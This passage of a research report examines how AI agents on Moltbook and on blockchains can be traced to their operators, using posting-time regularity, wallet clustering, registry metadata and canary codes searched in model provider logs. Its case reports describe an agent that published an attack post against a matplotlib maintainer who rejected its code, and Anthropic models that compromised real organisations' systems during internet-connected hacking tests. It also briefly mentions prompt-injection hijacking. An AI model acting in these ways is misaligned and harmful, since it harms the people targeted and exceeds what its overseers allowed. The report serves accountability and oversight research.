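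Moltbook encouraged agents to talk about their owners. Li reports that its instruction file suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today". Phrases such as "my human" appeared in 17.2% of content before a shutdown of the site in early February and in 4.4% afterwards. Li attributes the drop to a temporary disruption of these suggestions. The disclosure figures come from posts written by 2 February, when the phrases were still common, so agents on a site with different instructions might reveal much less.

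Resemblance in style poorly predicted which agents disclosed information. Agents whose overall similarity to their owners was one standard deviation higher were only 1.32 percentage points more likely to have disclosed something, so an agent that sounds nothing like its operator may still mention where they work.

Over a longer period, Zerhoudi and colleagues found email addresses, internet addresses and 12,470 different Ethereum addresses in content posted on Moltbook, and confirmed transaction histories for 3,529 of the Ethereum addresses. An agent that posts its own wallet address connects its social account to the ledger, so nobody has to match amounts or dates. But a posted address can also belong to someone else or to a token's contract, so it does not by itself show who controls the wallet. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) published a collection of 232,000 posts after removing personal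 data from the text. According to the paper, other Moltbook datasets do not remove it.

### Regular posting as a sign of autonomy

All these comparisons assume that agents wrote the posts. If owners wrote some of them, part of the measured resemblance is between owners and their own writing. Li tried to detect human involvement from the times of the posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, which a person prompting it by hand will disrupt.

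Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a coefficient of 1.44. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The data cover 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had made the minimum five posts. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. These shares exclude the 82% of agents that posted less often.

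Li had no posts of known origin and tested the method mainly using the shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for about 44 hours by Li's account, and cancelled every agent's login when it came back. Li reasoned that agents with attentive humans would return first. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

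The paper is inconsistent about this test. The 36.9% does not match the 54.8% in the main classification, and the paper does not explain the difference. In one passage, irregular agents return first because people had to log them in again, but in another, regular agents resume before the humans do because they needed no new login. The stated shutdown times, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart, not 44. Li's data also include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

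More seriously, a shutdown makes regular agents look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the 14 days, except during a 44-hour outage, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of 1.02. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced. With a 68-hour outage, the coefficient would be about 1.56.

Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for the outage. Any agent that posted often before the shutdown and returned soon afterwards would have this long gap in its record, so the 87.7% may partly measure the outage. Li's results for shorter periods fit this explanation. Only 9.2% of agents counted as autonomous between 30 January and 2 February, but 47.9% did in the days after the restart, when the outage no longer interrupted the record.

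Agents can also post irregularly without any outage or human prompting, because an agent decides at each heartbeat whether it has anything to post. If it posts at a random fraction p of its heartbeats, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts is √(1 − p). This falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four would have a coefficient of 0.87.

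OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so switching the computer off at night would add more long gaps between posts. Changes to Moltbook also affect timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to its instruction files in 40 days, and found that new hard limits altered the agents' behaviour immediately. Irregular posting is therefore only weak evidence that a person was involved. Regular posting is reasonable evidence that a schedule is running, although a person could have set the schedule and written the posts.

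Luo and colleagues checked their results against Li's threshold by removing 2,142 agents with a coefficient above 1.0, and 32 of the 37 correlations were still significant. But calculating the coefficient requires at least three posts, and only 4,197 of their 10,659 agents had that many. The other 61% stayed in the sample whether or not a human was writing for them. Luo and colleagues also point out that posts arrived almost evenly around the clock, but this pattern does not rule out human authors, because many people in different time zones could produce a similar one.

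Even a perfect test of autonomy would not identify the operator. Li compared the agents' timing with their owners' type of X account, based on follower numbers and the form of the handle, and found no association (test statistic 16.5, against about 16 expected by chance; P = 0.42). These traits are crude, and the comparison did not include the owner's time zone. The hours at which somebody prompts an agent by hand might reveal the time zone, as transaction times do for some human users' wallets.

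Timing was more useful for linking accounts to each other. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data, almost all on a single day. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four with a script. However, their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts, and Li accepts that this could mean several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

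## Observations of agent wallets: which signals are missing and which are new

Two systems that came into use in 2025 and 2026 leave public records of agents on blockchains. ERC-8004 is a registry where anyone can create an entry for an agent, and x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for online services. These records let researchers study agent wallets directly instead of extrapolating from human ones. But neither system requires the operator's name or proves that a language model is involved.

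### What a registry entry contains

ERC-8004 reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, an owner's address and a link to a registration file, which can hold the agent's name, its description, the web addresses of its services and a list of its entries on other blockchains. The Reputation Registry stores scores that other addresses give the agent. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into use on the networks Xiong, Li and colleagues studied.

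Each entry also has a payment wallet, which is the owner's address by default. To use a different wallet, the owner must supply a signature from it to prove control. An operator who wants to keep the agent's income separate from the registering account therefore has to take an extra step. Later edits do not erase earlier ones from the registry's event log, and Xiong and colleagues used that log to rebuild every agent's past file links and payment wallets.

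Nobody checks the contents of the file, and an owner can claim someone else's entry on another network. The format may also change. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents had reached final status.

### What a payment shows

An x402 purchase starts when a program requests something that costs money, such as a price feed. The server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and its payment terms. The program signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, usually USDC, and sends the request again. A facilitator, a service that relays payments, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

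The ledger then records the usual transfer details and a one-time number, but not what the program bought or whether the seller delivered it. Other transfers can use the same kind of authorisation, so researchers recognise x402 payments mainly by the facilitator's address. The facilitator appears as the sender of the transaction, but the payer is the address that signed the authorisation.

Matching a payment to a registered agent is harder still, because several agents can share one payment wallet. In one marketplace, buyers pay into a common escrow contract, which holds the money and later pays the seller. Xiong and colleagues found 669 reviews on Base, a low-cost network built on Ethereum, that cited a payment's one-time number. Of those payments, 668 had gone to the same escrow contract. None of the sellers' addresses in the escrow data matched a payment wallet in the registry. A payment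 can be attributed to an agent only if it went directly to a wallet that only that agent had declared at the time.

### Many entries, fewer operators

Three studies have counted registrations across several networks: the one by Xiong and colleagues, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Shen, Zhang and colleagues have since updated their figures.

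| Study | Count up to | Networks | All entries | BNB Smart Chain | Base | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May 2026 | 3 | 173,473 | 90,145 | 50,985 | 32,343 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 August 2026 | 26 | 386,665 | 238,206 | 40,591 | 29,172 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 September 2026 | 16 | 530,266 | 324,450 | 80,641 | 50,657 |

The cumulative registration figures for Base and Ethereum are lower in August than in May, although a cumulative total cannot fall. Jin and colleagues took their numbers from a public registry interface, which probably omits some entries.

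Most entries are not working agents. In May, only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries, which 394 wallets came to own. All of them were created within 7.7 hours, up to 182 in a single transaction. Only 72 had a file that Liu could retrieve and read.

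The number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of operators. On the Avalanche network, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. On BNB Smart Chain the average was 1.2, which Shen and colleagues think fits people creating many wallets to collect free tokens rather than broad participation. Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of operators. An account associated with Nookplot, a registration platform, received 6,975 entries on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so it was a distributor rather than the operator of 6,975 agents.

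Payments are even more concentrated. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 136.7 million x402 payments on Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. In 21.2% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, and only 15.0% reached anyone outside a known cluster. The 112 busiest wallets are needed to account for more than half of all payments, but only three operators are needed once linked wallets are grouped.

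Clustering attributes most of the payments but few of the wallets. Ling and colleagues could not attribute 457,400 of the 491,587 wallets that paid. The method works well on large fleets that make millions of payments, but it will probably miss an operator with a single agent that rarely pays.

Other payment counts differ in scope. Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments on Base in 30 days, made by 16,892 buyers and averaging 5.5 cents. Shen and colleagues counted only 432,913 in ten months because they followed a single payment contract, which most x402 traffic bypasses.

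### Human habits in agent wallets

The table covers the signals that researchers have used on human wallets.

| Human signal | What happens when an agent uses the wallet | Measured for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythm | Disappears if the agent runs all day, may survive if a person triggers it | Yes, but not as a way to find the operator |
| Fee choice | Disappears if a facilitator or wallet company pays | No |
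| Portfolio | Disappears if the wallet holds only one stablecoin, survives if it trades | Trades counted, holdings not matched to anyone |
| Exact amounts | Much weaker for fixed-price purchases, may survive in funding payments | Partly |
| Counterparties | Survive in direct payments, hidden by shared escrow | Partly, but not for linking old and new wallets |
| Public talk about trades | Weaker if the operator keeps quiet, stronger if the agent publishes payment details | Only for payment details in reviews |

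**Daily rhythm.** Ling and colleagues fitted a daily wave to the payments of each wallet that had at least 50, then divided the wave's amplitude by the wallet's average payment rate. A wallet that pays equally often at all hours scores 0. The median was 0.79 for wallets that paid advertised services with no known link to an operator's cluster. At that value, payments peak at 1.79 times the average rate and fall to 0.21 times that rate at the quietest hour. The median was 0.12 for wallets in linked clusters and 0.08 for those that paid themselves or belonged to closed loops.

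An agent that waits for a person's requests may therefore be active at the same hours as that person. However, the measure shows how concentrated the payments are, not whether a pattern repeats from day to day. An agent started by a timer at nine every morning would score close to the maximum of 2, and so would one that made 50 purchases in a single afternoon and then stopped. Ling and colleagues did not know who used any of the wallets and did not test whether a wallet's peak hour could be used to match it to a person.

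**Fee choice.** In an x402 payment, the facilitator sets the network fee, so the fee doesn't reveal the payer's preferences. Losing this signal matters little, since fees were barely better than chance at linking human wallets. An agent that pays its own fees might still reveal its operator's settings, but none of these studies tested that.

**Exact amounts.** An unusual payment amount was among the most revealing facts about a human user, but agents mostly buy at fixed prices. Half of the payments that Shen and colleagues counted were for $0.0012 or less. On Solana, another large blockchain, Ling and colleagues found that 35.4% of payments were for exactly 0.05 USDC and that the five most common amounts made up 92.9%. Learning that a payment was for 0.05 USDC therefore provides only 1.5 bits of information, and the amount reflects the seller's price list more than it reflects the buyer.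 The sums an operator uses to top up a wallet could still be distinctive.

**Portfolio.** A wallet that holds only USDC has no portfolio to match, but some agent wallets do trade. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer services through MCP, a standard for connecting language models to tools. Of these, 445 had sent a transaction in 2026, and 15% of their 87,359 transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges. Some of the 605 may be their owners' personal wallets, because the registry uses the owner's address by default. In that case the trades could be a person's, and the usual methods for identifying human traders would apply.

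**Counterparties.** The people and services a wallet pays were the best evidence for linking two human wallets. Agents' counterparties share unusually few customers. When Ling and colleagues compared pairs of the 40 largest recipients on Base, the typical pair had no payer in common. Knowing whom a wallet pays can therefore place it in one group of customers, but that group may be very large. A single recipient took 64.5% of the payments on Solana, so knowing that a payment went there gives only about 0.6 bits of information. Most Solana payers also sent at least nine-tenths of their payments to one recipient, which leaves little pattern to compare with another wallet.

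**Public talk about trades.** If an operator never posts about an agent's purchases, outsiders have no posts to match to its transactions. But the agent's own records can identify a payment more precisely than a post would. A review in the Reputation Registry may link to a file containing the payment's one-time number, which leads to exactly one transaction. Xiong and colleagues found such proof in at most 0.6% of reviews on any of the three networks, and the registry does not check it.

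### Signals that automation adds

Automation also creates regularities that human wallets seldom have. Most of these are more useful for linking wallets to each other than for identifying who owns them.

| Added signal | What it may reveal | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedules | Wallets that start, act or stop together | Outages and launches that affect many operators |
| Reused code and templates | Agents built in the same way | Popular templates |
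| Common funding | Wallets filled from one source | Exchanges and wallet companies |
| Shared fee sponsor | Customers of one facilitator | A few facilitators serve almost everyone |
| Registry metadata | An owner's address, a website or an email address | False entries and registration platforms |
| Traits of the model | Possibly the model in use | Not measured in wallets |

Payments at perfectly regular intervals show that a timer is running, which is normal for an agent. Wallets that change their behaviour at the same time give stronger evidence of common control. In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within the same two seconds. One program probably controlled all three, although a facilitator could also have cut them off together. In another cluster, 70% of the wallets made their first payment on the same day, which is weaker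 evidence because a product launch can bring in many unrelated customers at once.

**Code and templates.** Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 registered agents, but only 14,530 distinct texts among them. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates covered 85% of the agents with a usable description, so knowing that an agent uses one of the two gives less than a quarter of a bit of identifying information. A text that appears on only five agents would be far better evidence of a common author. Transactions can also follow templates. One operator address funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. Fifty-six of these wallets had the same history of eight transactions followed by ten consecutive reviews, with no activity afterwards.

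Reused contract code could link agents that have smart accounts, but such agents may be rare. Shen and colleagues collected 560 code repositories, and only 2 mention the smart-account standards ERC-4337 or EIP-7702. They conclude that agents overwhelmingly sign with plain keys or use the operator's own wallet. That is plausible for open-source projects, but a repository that calls a wallet company's service might use smart accounts without mentioning either standard.

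**Fee sponsors.** Every x402 payment reveals its facilitator. Coinbase relayed 63.5% of payments on Base, so knowing that it relayed a given payment provides 0.65 bits of information. Based on Ling and colleagues' counts for all 30 facilitators, the average is about 1.8 bits. A rarely used facilitator can reveal much more, since one relayed only 95 of the 136.7 million payments.

A truthful registry entry can reveal more about a wallet's operator than all the behavioural signals combined, because it may link the wallet directly to a website or an owner's address. Liu found email addresses in a few service declarations and removed them before publishing the dataset. Entries can also link wallets on different blockchains, but of the 173,473 agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, only 629 (0.4%) had entries declaring more than one main network.

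None of these studies examined whether an agent's payments reveal which language model it uses. Two models might choose different services or react differently to a price rise, but recognising the model from its payments, as from its writing style, would not identify the operator.

### Why bot detection struggles with agents

Studies of fake trading and of Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, have produced several ways to recognise automated wallets. Ling and colleagues sort these into six criteria: one party on both sides of a deal, closed loops of money, trades with no economic effect, suspiciously round or repeated sums, coordinated timing, and wallets that deal with only one venue. These criteria are based on the assumption that an honest user behaves like a person. But an honest agent also works around the clock, pays the same small sum thousands of times and may get its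 money from a company that funds many other agents.

Ling and colleagues argue that the only dependable test left is whether money reaches someone outside the payer's control. This test can expose fake demand, but it does not distinguish an agent from a simpler script or identify an operator.

Operators of large fleets kept their wallets and used them for weeks or months. Only about 2% of the wallets in closed loops and linked clusters were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all paying wallets. Another common rule, that a wallet used once and abandoned is probably a bot, was therefore wrong here.

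To assess the wallets outside any cluster, Ling and colleagues asked seven people to judge 500 payers from summaries of their behaviour, then trained three models on the 438 clear verdicts. By majority vote, the models flagged 87.8% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is higher than expected, because each model had recognised only about 84% or 85% of the wallets that the judges called manufactured. Even if every unattributed payer were manufactured, the models should have flagged only about 85%. A majority vote may do slightly better than one model, but the unattributed wallets probably also differ from the labelled sample. Ling and colleagues warn that the judges may have mistaken ordinary agent behaviour for manufactured traffic, and they keep this estimate out of their main results.

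### Two hundred wallets from one address

Common funding is the most productive of the new signals. Suppose an address, F, sends 50 USDC to each of 200 new wallets, which then make thousands of small purchases. An investigator looks up the first incoming payment of every wallet, finds F each time and puts all 200 in one cluster. If the cluster is correct, the investigator has to search for an operator only once instead of 200 times. But F is only another address, so the investigator still doesn't know who the operator is.

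The next step is to trace F's own money. Say F received 10,000 USDC from an address G, and G received it from an exchange. The exchange pays thousands of customers from the same wallet, so the ledger shows only that one of them withdrew money to G. The exchange's private records show which one. Even that customer may not be the operator, because they could have sold the USDC to somebody else. And if the money came through a mixer, the trail might never reach a company that has identified its customer.

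Real cases follow this pattern. The three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 got their first money from two exchanges, Binance and Gate, and Ling and colleagues could not trace them any further. In the largest cluster, one funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98.3% of the money to the funder. The clustering showed only which wallets belonged together. The company's name, lnpay, came from a public catalogue that advertised the recipient under the company's own web domain.

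A human user's new wallet normally needs some ether for fees, so whoever sent the first ether is a natural lead. An agent paying through x402 needs no ether because the facilitator pays the fees, so the investigator has to follow the USDC instead.

### When clustering joins strangers

Now suppose that F belongs to a wallet company with 50 customers, each running four agents. The ledger looks the same as before. Clustering by common funder links all 200 wallets to one another, which makes 19,900 pairs. Only 300 of these pairs (six for each customer) have the same operator, a precision of 1.5%. The cluster correctly identifies the company's customers as a group, but treating it as one operator would blame all 50 customers for one agent's conduct.

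Ling and colleagues try to prevent such errors by accepting a funder only if almost all of its payments go to one fleet and its recipient. They never merge wallets through exchanges, bridges between blockchains or other widely shared addresses. They also look for a second sign, such as money returning to the funder. If they drop every linked cluster that lacks this second sign, the share of payments that are circular or stay within a cluster falls from 85.0% to 72.4%.

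A second sign helps less in identifying who instructed the agents. A wallet company could fund its customers' wallets, activate them on the same day and collect their payments, so all three signs would have one cause. The lnpay cluster shows this difficulty, because Ling and colleagues cite the company's product page as an example of a service that funds agent wallets from one treasury. They therefore describe the cluster's payments as internal and do not claim that one party controls all the wallets.

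Xiong and colleagues use a looser rule to find reviewers who may be working together. They trace each reviewer's first funding back to its source and group reviewers who share a source, which flags 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. The rule leaves out smart contracts as funders, but they describe no exclusion for exchanges, which often send customers' withdrawals from ordinary EOAs. Two strangers who bought ether from the same exchange could therefore end up in one group. The evidence is stronger for some groups, such as 20 reviewers with a common funder who wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, but the overall percentages may include many unrelated people.

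Popular frameworks cause false merges even between wallets that share no money. Agents whose operators keep a framework's default settings may have the same schedule, description and list of services, and these matches show only that the agents use the same framework.

Clustering also misses true links. If an operator funds each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange, the wallets' only common funder is the exchange, which careful clustering rules exclude. None of these studies had a set of wallets with known operators to check its clusters against, so it is unknown how often either error happens with agents.

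## Experiment and case reports: finding operators through service records

A search of the public ledger often ends at a company, such as the exchange that sent the wallet its first funds. That company keeps service records, which are data about its customers and how they use its service. A single entry can identify an operator, whereas most public signals only narrow the list of candidates. But an investigator first has to work out which company to ask, and the company has to find the right entry among millions.

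### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the right entry in a model provider's log. Someone places a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. An agent normally passes what it reads to its language model, so the canary appears in the log next to the customer account that made the call.

Suppose an agent is sending someone threatening messages. The victim reports them to an authority, such as a police unit, that has registered with the model providers. The authority replies to the agent with a message containing a random reference code and notes the time. It then asks each participating provider to search for the code in sessions that were active around then. A provider that finds the code can look up the account behind the session. It can then warn the operator, suspend the account or, where the law allows, give the account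 details to the authority.

Some agents don't accept messages. The authority then has to predict which pages or files the agent will read next, put canaries there and record when the agent opens them. This is easier with an agent that checks the same page every hour than with one that keeps choosing new targets.

A search doesn't require the operator's cooperation, but the provider must have kept its logs, and it must search them honestly and not warn the operator about the investigation. Victims cannot request a search themselves, a restriction meant to limit providers' workload and prevent abuse.

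Watermarks are hidden patterns that a provider can build into a model's output. They can show which model wrote a text, but not which customer asked for it. A canary travels in the other direction, from the outside world into the customer's session.

The method is useful only if harmful agents depend on outside providers. Chocron and colleagues cite two cases where they did. Anthropic reported that a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on roughly thirty targets. In the other case, a lone attacker reportedly used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The attackers controlled their own infrastructure, but their model calls went through customer accounts.

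### Results on simulated logs

In simulated conversations where the text reached the model unchanged, the search found nearly all the random codes and made almost no false matches. Some tests used UUIDs, standard identifiers with 122 random bits. Picking one session out of a million takes only 20 bits, so a chance match is practically impossible.

However, an agent's own software can remove a code by accident. Many web agents reduce a page to its readable text before the model sees it, which removes codes from the hidden parts of the page. Codes in the visible text survived simple cleaning almost intact. Even when a language model extracted the text, each of these codes survived more than 60% of the time.

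A canary can also be a feature of the content's meaning, such as a habit of speech or the character of a charity's website. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts, estimates which of these features each session contains. Any single feature is fairly common, so the authority adds several and the provider reports a match only if enough appear. These canaries are meant to catch operators who alter incoming text to avoid being traced. Altering the text weakens the method but can also make the agent worse at its task.

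Chocron and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task. In the conversation test, Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote chats and forum threads for agents in harmless roles, such as customer support, and harmful roles, such as scammer. The web test used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. In the hacking test, an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B tried to break into 15 practice websites and recover a hidden string from each.

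| Task | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rates depend heavily on which features the authority uses and how readily the classifier detects them. An earlier version of the paper used page layouts as features and found almost no false matches on about 7,000 web pages when a match required at least two of five features. The current version uses types of website, such as local businesses or charities, and its false-match rate for web pages is far higher.

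In the hacking test, five of seven features had to appear for a match. A strict classifier setting found 72% of marked sessions and wrongly matched 0.1% of unmarked ones. A looser setting found every marked session but wrongly matched 3.8% of unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the looser setting after seeing the results, so it may do worse on new data.

Features also tend to appear together. At the looser setting, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of the 28 features (22.5%) in sessions with no canaries. If each feature appeared independently at that rate, at least five of a given seven would appear in only 0.8% of sessions. The measured rate is nearly five times higher, presumably because some pages contain enough varied material to set off many detectors at once.

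### Searching a provider's real traffic

A false-match rate of 1.5% is a problem when a provider has many sessions to search. Among 10,000 unmarked sessions, it would produce about 150 false matches alongside the session the authority wants. The 10.6% rate for web pages would produce more than 1,000 false matches. The provider would need a rate below 0.01% to expect fewer than one.

Chocron and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates by how well they match and having staff review a short list, not triggering penalties automatically. Repeating the test might help more than ranking. Suppose the authority marks the same agent three times, each account has one session in each search, and errors are independent. About 0.03 wrong accounts in 10,000 would then be expected to match all three times, while the right account would have a 90% chance of doing so. In practice, the errors would not be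 fully independent. For example, a customer whose agent reads charity websites all day might match every time the authority used that feature.

Random codes avoid this problem, so the method seems good at finding operators who are careless or unaware of the harm, but much worse at finding those who are trying to hide. The tests also did not use a real provider's logs. The largest search for random codes covered 13,000 simulated sessions, and search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. A provider can split such a search across many machines, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than false matches.

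Other limits would apply even to a perfect search. Chocron and colleagues leave out agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware. They argue that attackers often accept the risk of using a provider because the most capable models are available only through one. This argument weakens as downloadable models improve. Chocron and colleagues also tested only a few model families, did not follow one operator's campaign across several accounts, and did not fully test canaries placed along an agent's expected route.

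The account may not lead to the right person either. If the operator bought access through a reseller, the account at the model provider may belong to the reseller. The account could also be stolen. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hijacks the agent by hiding instructions in a page it reads, so even a correct match identifies the operator rather than the attacker.

None of these experiments involved a wallet. The authority has no way to send a canary to an agent that only makes payments, but an agent that buys data must receive a reply from the seller. A cooperating seller could in principle include a canary in that reply, and a match in a model provider's log would then link the paying address to an account with that provider. This would fail if ordinary software handled the data without passing it to the language model.

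### Which company holds which record

A model provider's log is one of several service records that might identify an operator. Each record is useful to the extent that it links the agent's actions to information about a person.

| Service | What it can record about the agent | What it can record about a person | Where the trail may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, replies and times | Customer account | A model on private hardware, or a reseller |
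| Host | Network traffic and running programs | Customer account and payment details | The operator's own computer |
| Blockchain access provider | Addresses looked up and transactions sent | Internet address, sometimes a customer account | A private copy of the ledger, or requests sent by a wallet company |
| Wallet company | Addresses and transfer requests | Login, such as an email address | A disposable email address, or a key the operator keeps |
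| Payment intermediary | Payer, payee, amount and time | Often the seller's account and nothing about the payer | A payer with no account there |
| Exchange | Deposits and withdrawals | Name and identity documents | A customer who passed the money to somebody else |

An investigator may need records from both an exchange and a model provider. The exchange usually has the best evidence of a customer's name, because it has to check its customers' identities, but it has little evidence of what an agent did after the money left. The model provider has a detailed account of the agent's work, though it may have only an email address and a payment card for the customer.

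Investigators often start with internet (IP) addresses, but these are seldom enough to identify an operator. Chocron and colleagues point out that agents can easily change them, and that at best they identify the hosting company. A court order to that company could reveal its customer, but to get one, investigators must already know which company to ask and roughly which session they are looking for.

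### Wallet software that connects addresses

Most wallet programs do not keep a copy of the blockchain. To show a balance or send a payment, they contact a blockchain access provider, a company whose servers supply ledger data and pass on transactions. *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?* (2023) observed that one such company, Infura, could link a user's requests across websites and infer which services the user of a given wallet regularly visits. It also found that 13 of 100 browser-extension wallets sent the user's wallet address to outside companies. Coinbase's extension sent it to ten. Of the 20 outside companies the study ranked highest, 95% said in their privacy policies that they collected IP addresses.

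In a newer study, *The Masks We (Think We) Wear*, Wang, Dimova and colleagues (2026) examined 85 of the most popular Chrome wallet extensions, which together have 35.16 million users. They found that routine requests sent to access providers reveal links between a user's addresses. For example, if a wallet requests the balances of five addresses at the same moment, the provider has good reason to think that one person controls all five, even if the addresses have never paid each other and so show no connection on the ledger.

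Wang and colleagues also found leaks to websites. Most of the Ethereum wallets handled withdrawn permissions inconsistently and kept exposing addresses that the user had told them to stop sharing. Many were also accessible to outside content embedded in a page, such as an advertisement. A tracking company could then recognise the same wallet on different sites, including sites unrelated to cryptocurrency. The Hacker News' *Study of 85 Crypto Wallet Extensions Finds Address Leaks* (2026) explains that if a site already holds a visitor's name or email address, these leaks can link the wallet to that person.

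The website leaks do not affect an agent that runs without a browser, because no web page can interact with its wallet. They could affect an agent that controls an ordinary browser with one of these extensions installed, particularly if its operator uses the same browser.

Access providers can link wallets even when no browser is involved. An agent that signs its own transactions still has to look up balances and submit payments through some provider. If an operator runs 200 wallets through one customer account, the provider can group all 200 without any clustering. The provider would learn much less if a wallet company made the requests for its customers, since the requests would all seem to come from that company. Wang and colleagues measured only browser extensions, so it is unknown how often agents' wallets leak links in this way.

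### Four cases and what revealed the operator

Records are easiest to use when one company runs both the agent and the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking exercises, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review followed OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that three of its own models had compromised the systems of three organisations because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet.

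Anthropic began reading the transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the records that exposed the intrusions had existed for months by then. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a wider search went through 481 million transcripts. The simulated searches covered far fewer, but Anthropic was looking for its own models' behaviour and did not need to match a stranger's complaint to a customer.

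In a February 2026 case, the operator came forward only anonymously. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code contribution from an account called crabby-rathbun. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. Willison (2026) concluded from the account's behaviour and the crustacean emoji in its profile that the agent was running on OpenClaw, the program that Moltbook's agents use, but this did not identify the operator. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had yet claimed responsibility for it.

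In an anonymous statement in mid-February, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the operator's own files. The operator also switched between several AI models. If different companies served those models, each company would have had only part of the record.

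The Decoder adds that the operator apologised and said they had neither asked for the post nor read it before the agent published it. The public cannot check this, but a model provider's log might show whether a human instruction came before the post. Service records can therefore help establish what an operator asked for, as well as who the operator is.

The other two cases are useful because they concern automated activity on Ethereum, though nothing indicates that a language model ran the trading programs involved. In one, US prosecutors accused brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of fraudulently taking about $25 million from other traders' bots in 12 seconds. A judge acquitted both on 16 November 2026. According to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the judge ruled that prosecutors had not shown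 that the brothers made any material misrepresentation.

The May 2024 charges mention several kinds of record outside the ledger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleged that the brothers had used shell companies, private addresses and foreign exchanges, and had searched the web for information about the scheme. An official of the tax agency's criminal branch said that its investigators "simply followed the money", but the announcement does not specify which record first led to the brothers. Exchange accounts and company registers can supply a name, while investigators probably obtained the search histories only after they had suspects.

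The trial did not settle how reliable the tracing was, because the dispute was mainly about whether the conduct was a crime. The brothers' lawyers defended the trades as a legitimate strategy, and Blockworks wrote that the jury had to decide who, if anyone, had been defrauded rather than what had happened. The jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025.

The operator of jaredfromsubway.eth has stayed pseudonymous despite running one of the busiest programs on Ethereum. The bot makes money by "sandwiching" other people's trades, which means placing one trade just before somebody's purchase and another just after, so that the buyer pays more, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Highly active MEV bot known as jaredfromsubway.eth drained for $7.7 million* explains. The Block's *Jaredfromsubway.eth's MEV bot rakes in millions of dollars in three months* (2023) already described its operator as pseudonymous.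 A later version of the bot processed more than 85,000 transactions, and The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend* ties its address to roughly 70% of all sandwich attacks on the network.

In June 2026, an attacker used fake tokens to take about $7.5 million from the bot. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* discussed an account possibly connected to the bot but could not verify any link. After three years of very visible activity, the operator still had no confirmed public name, though an exchange might know it and have no reason to publish it.

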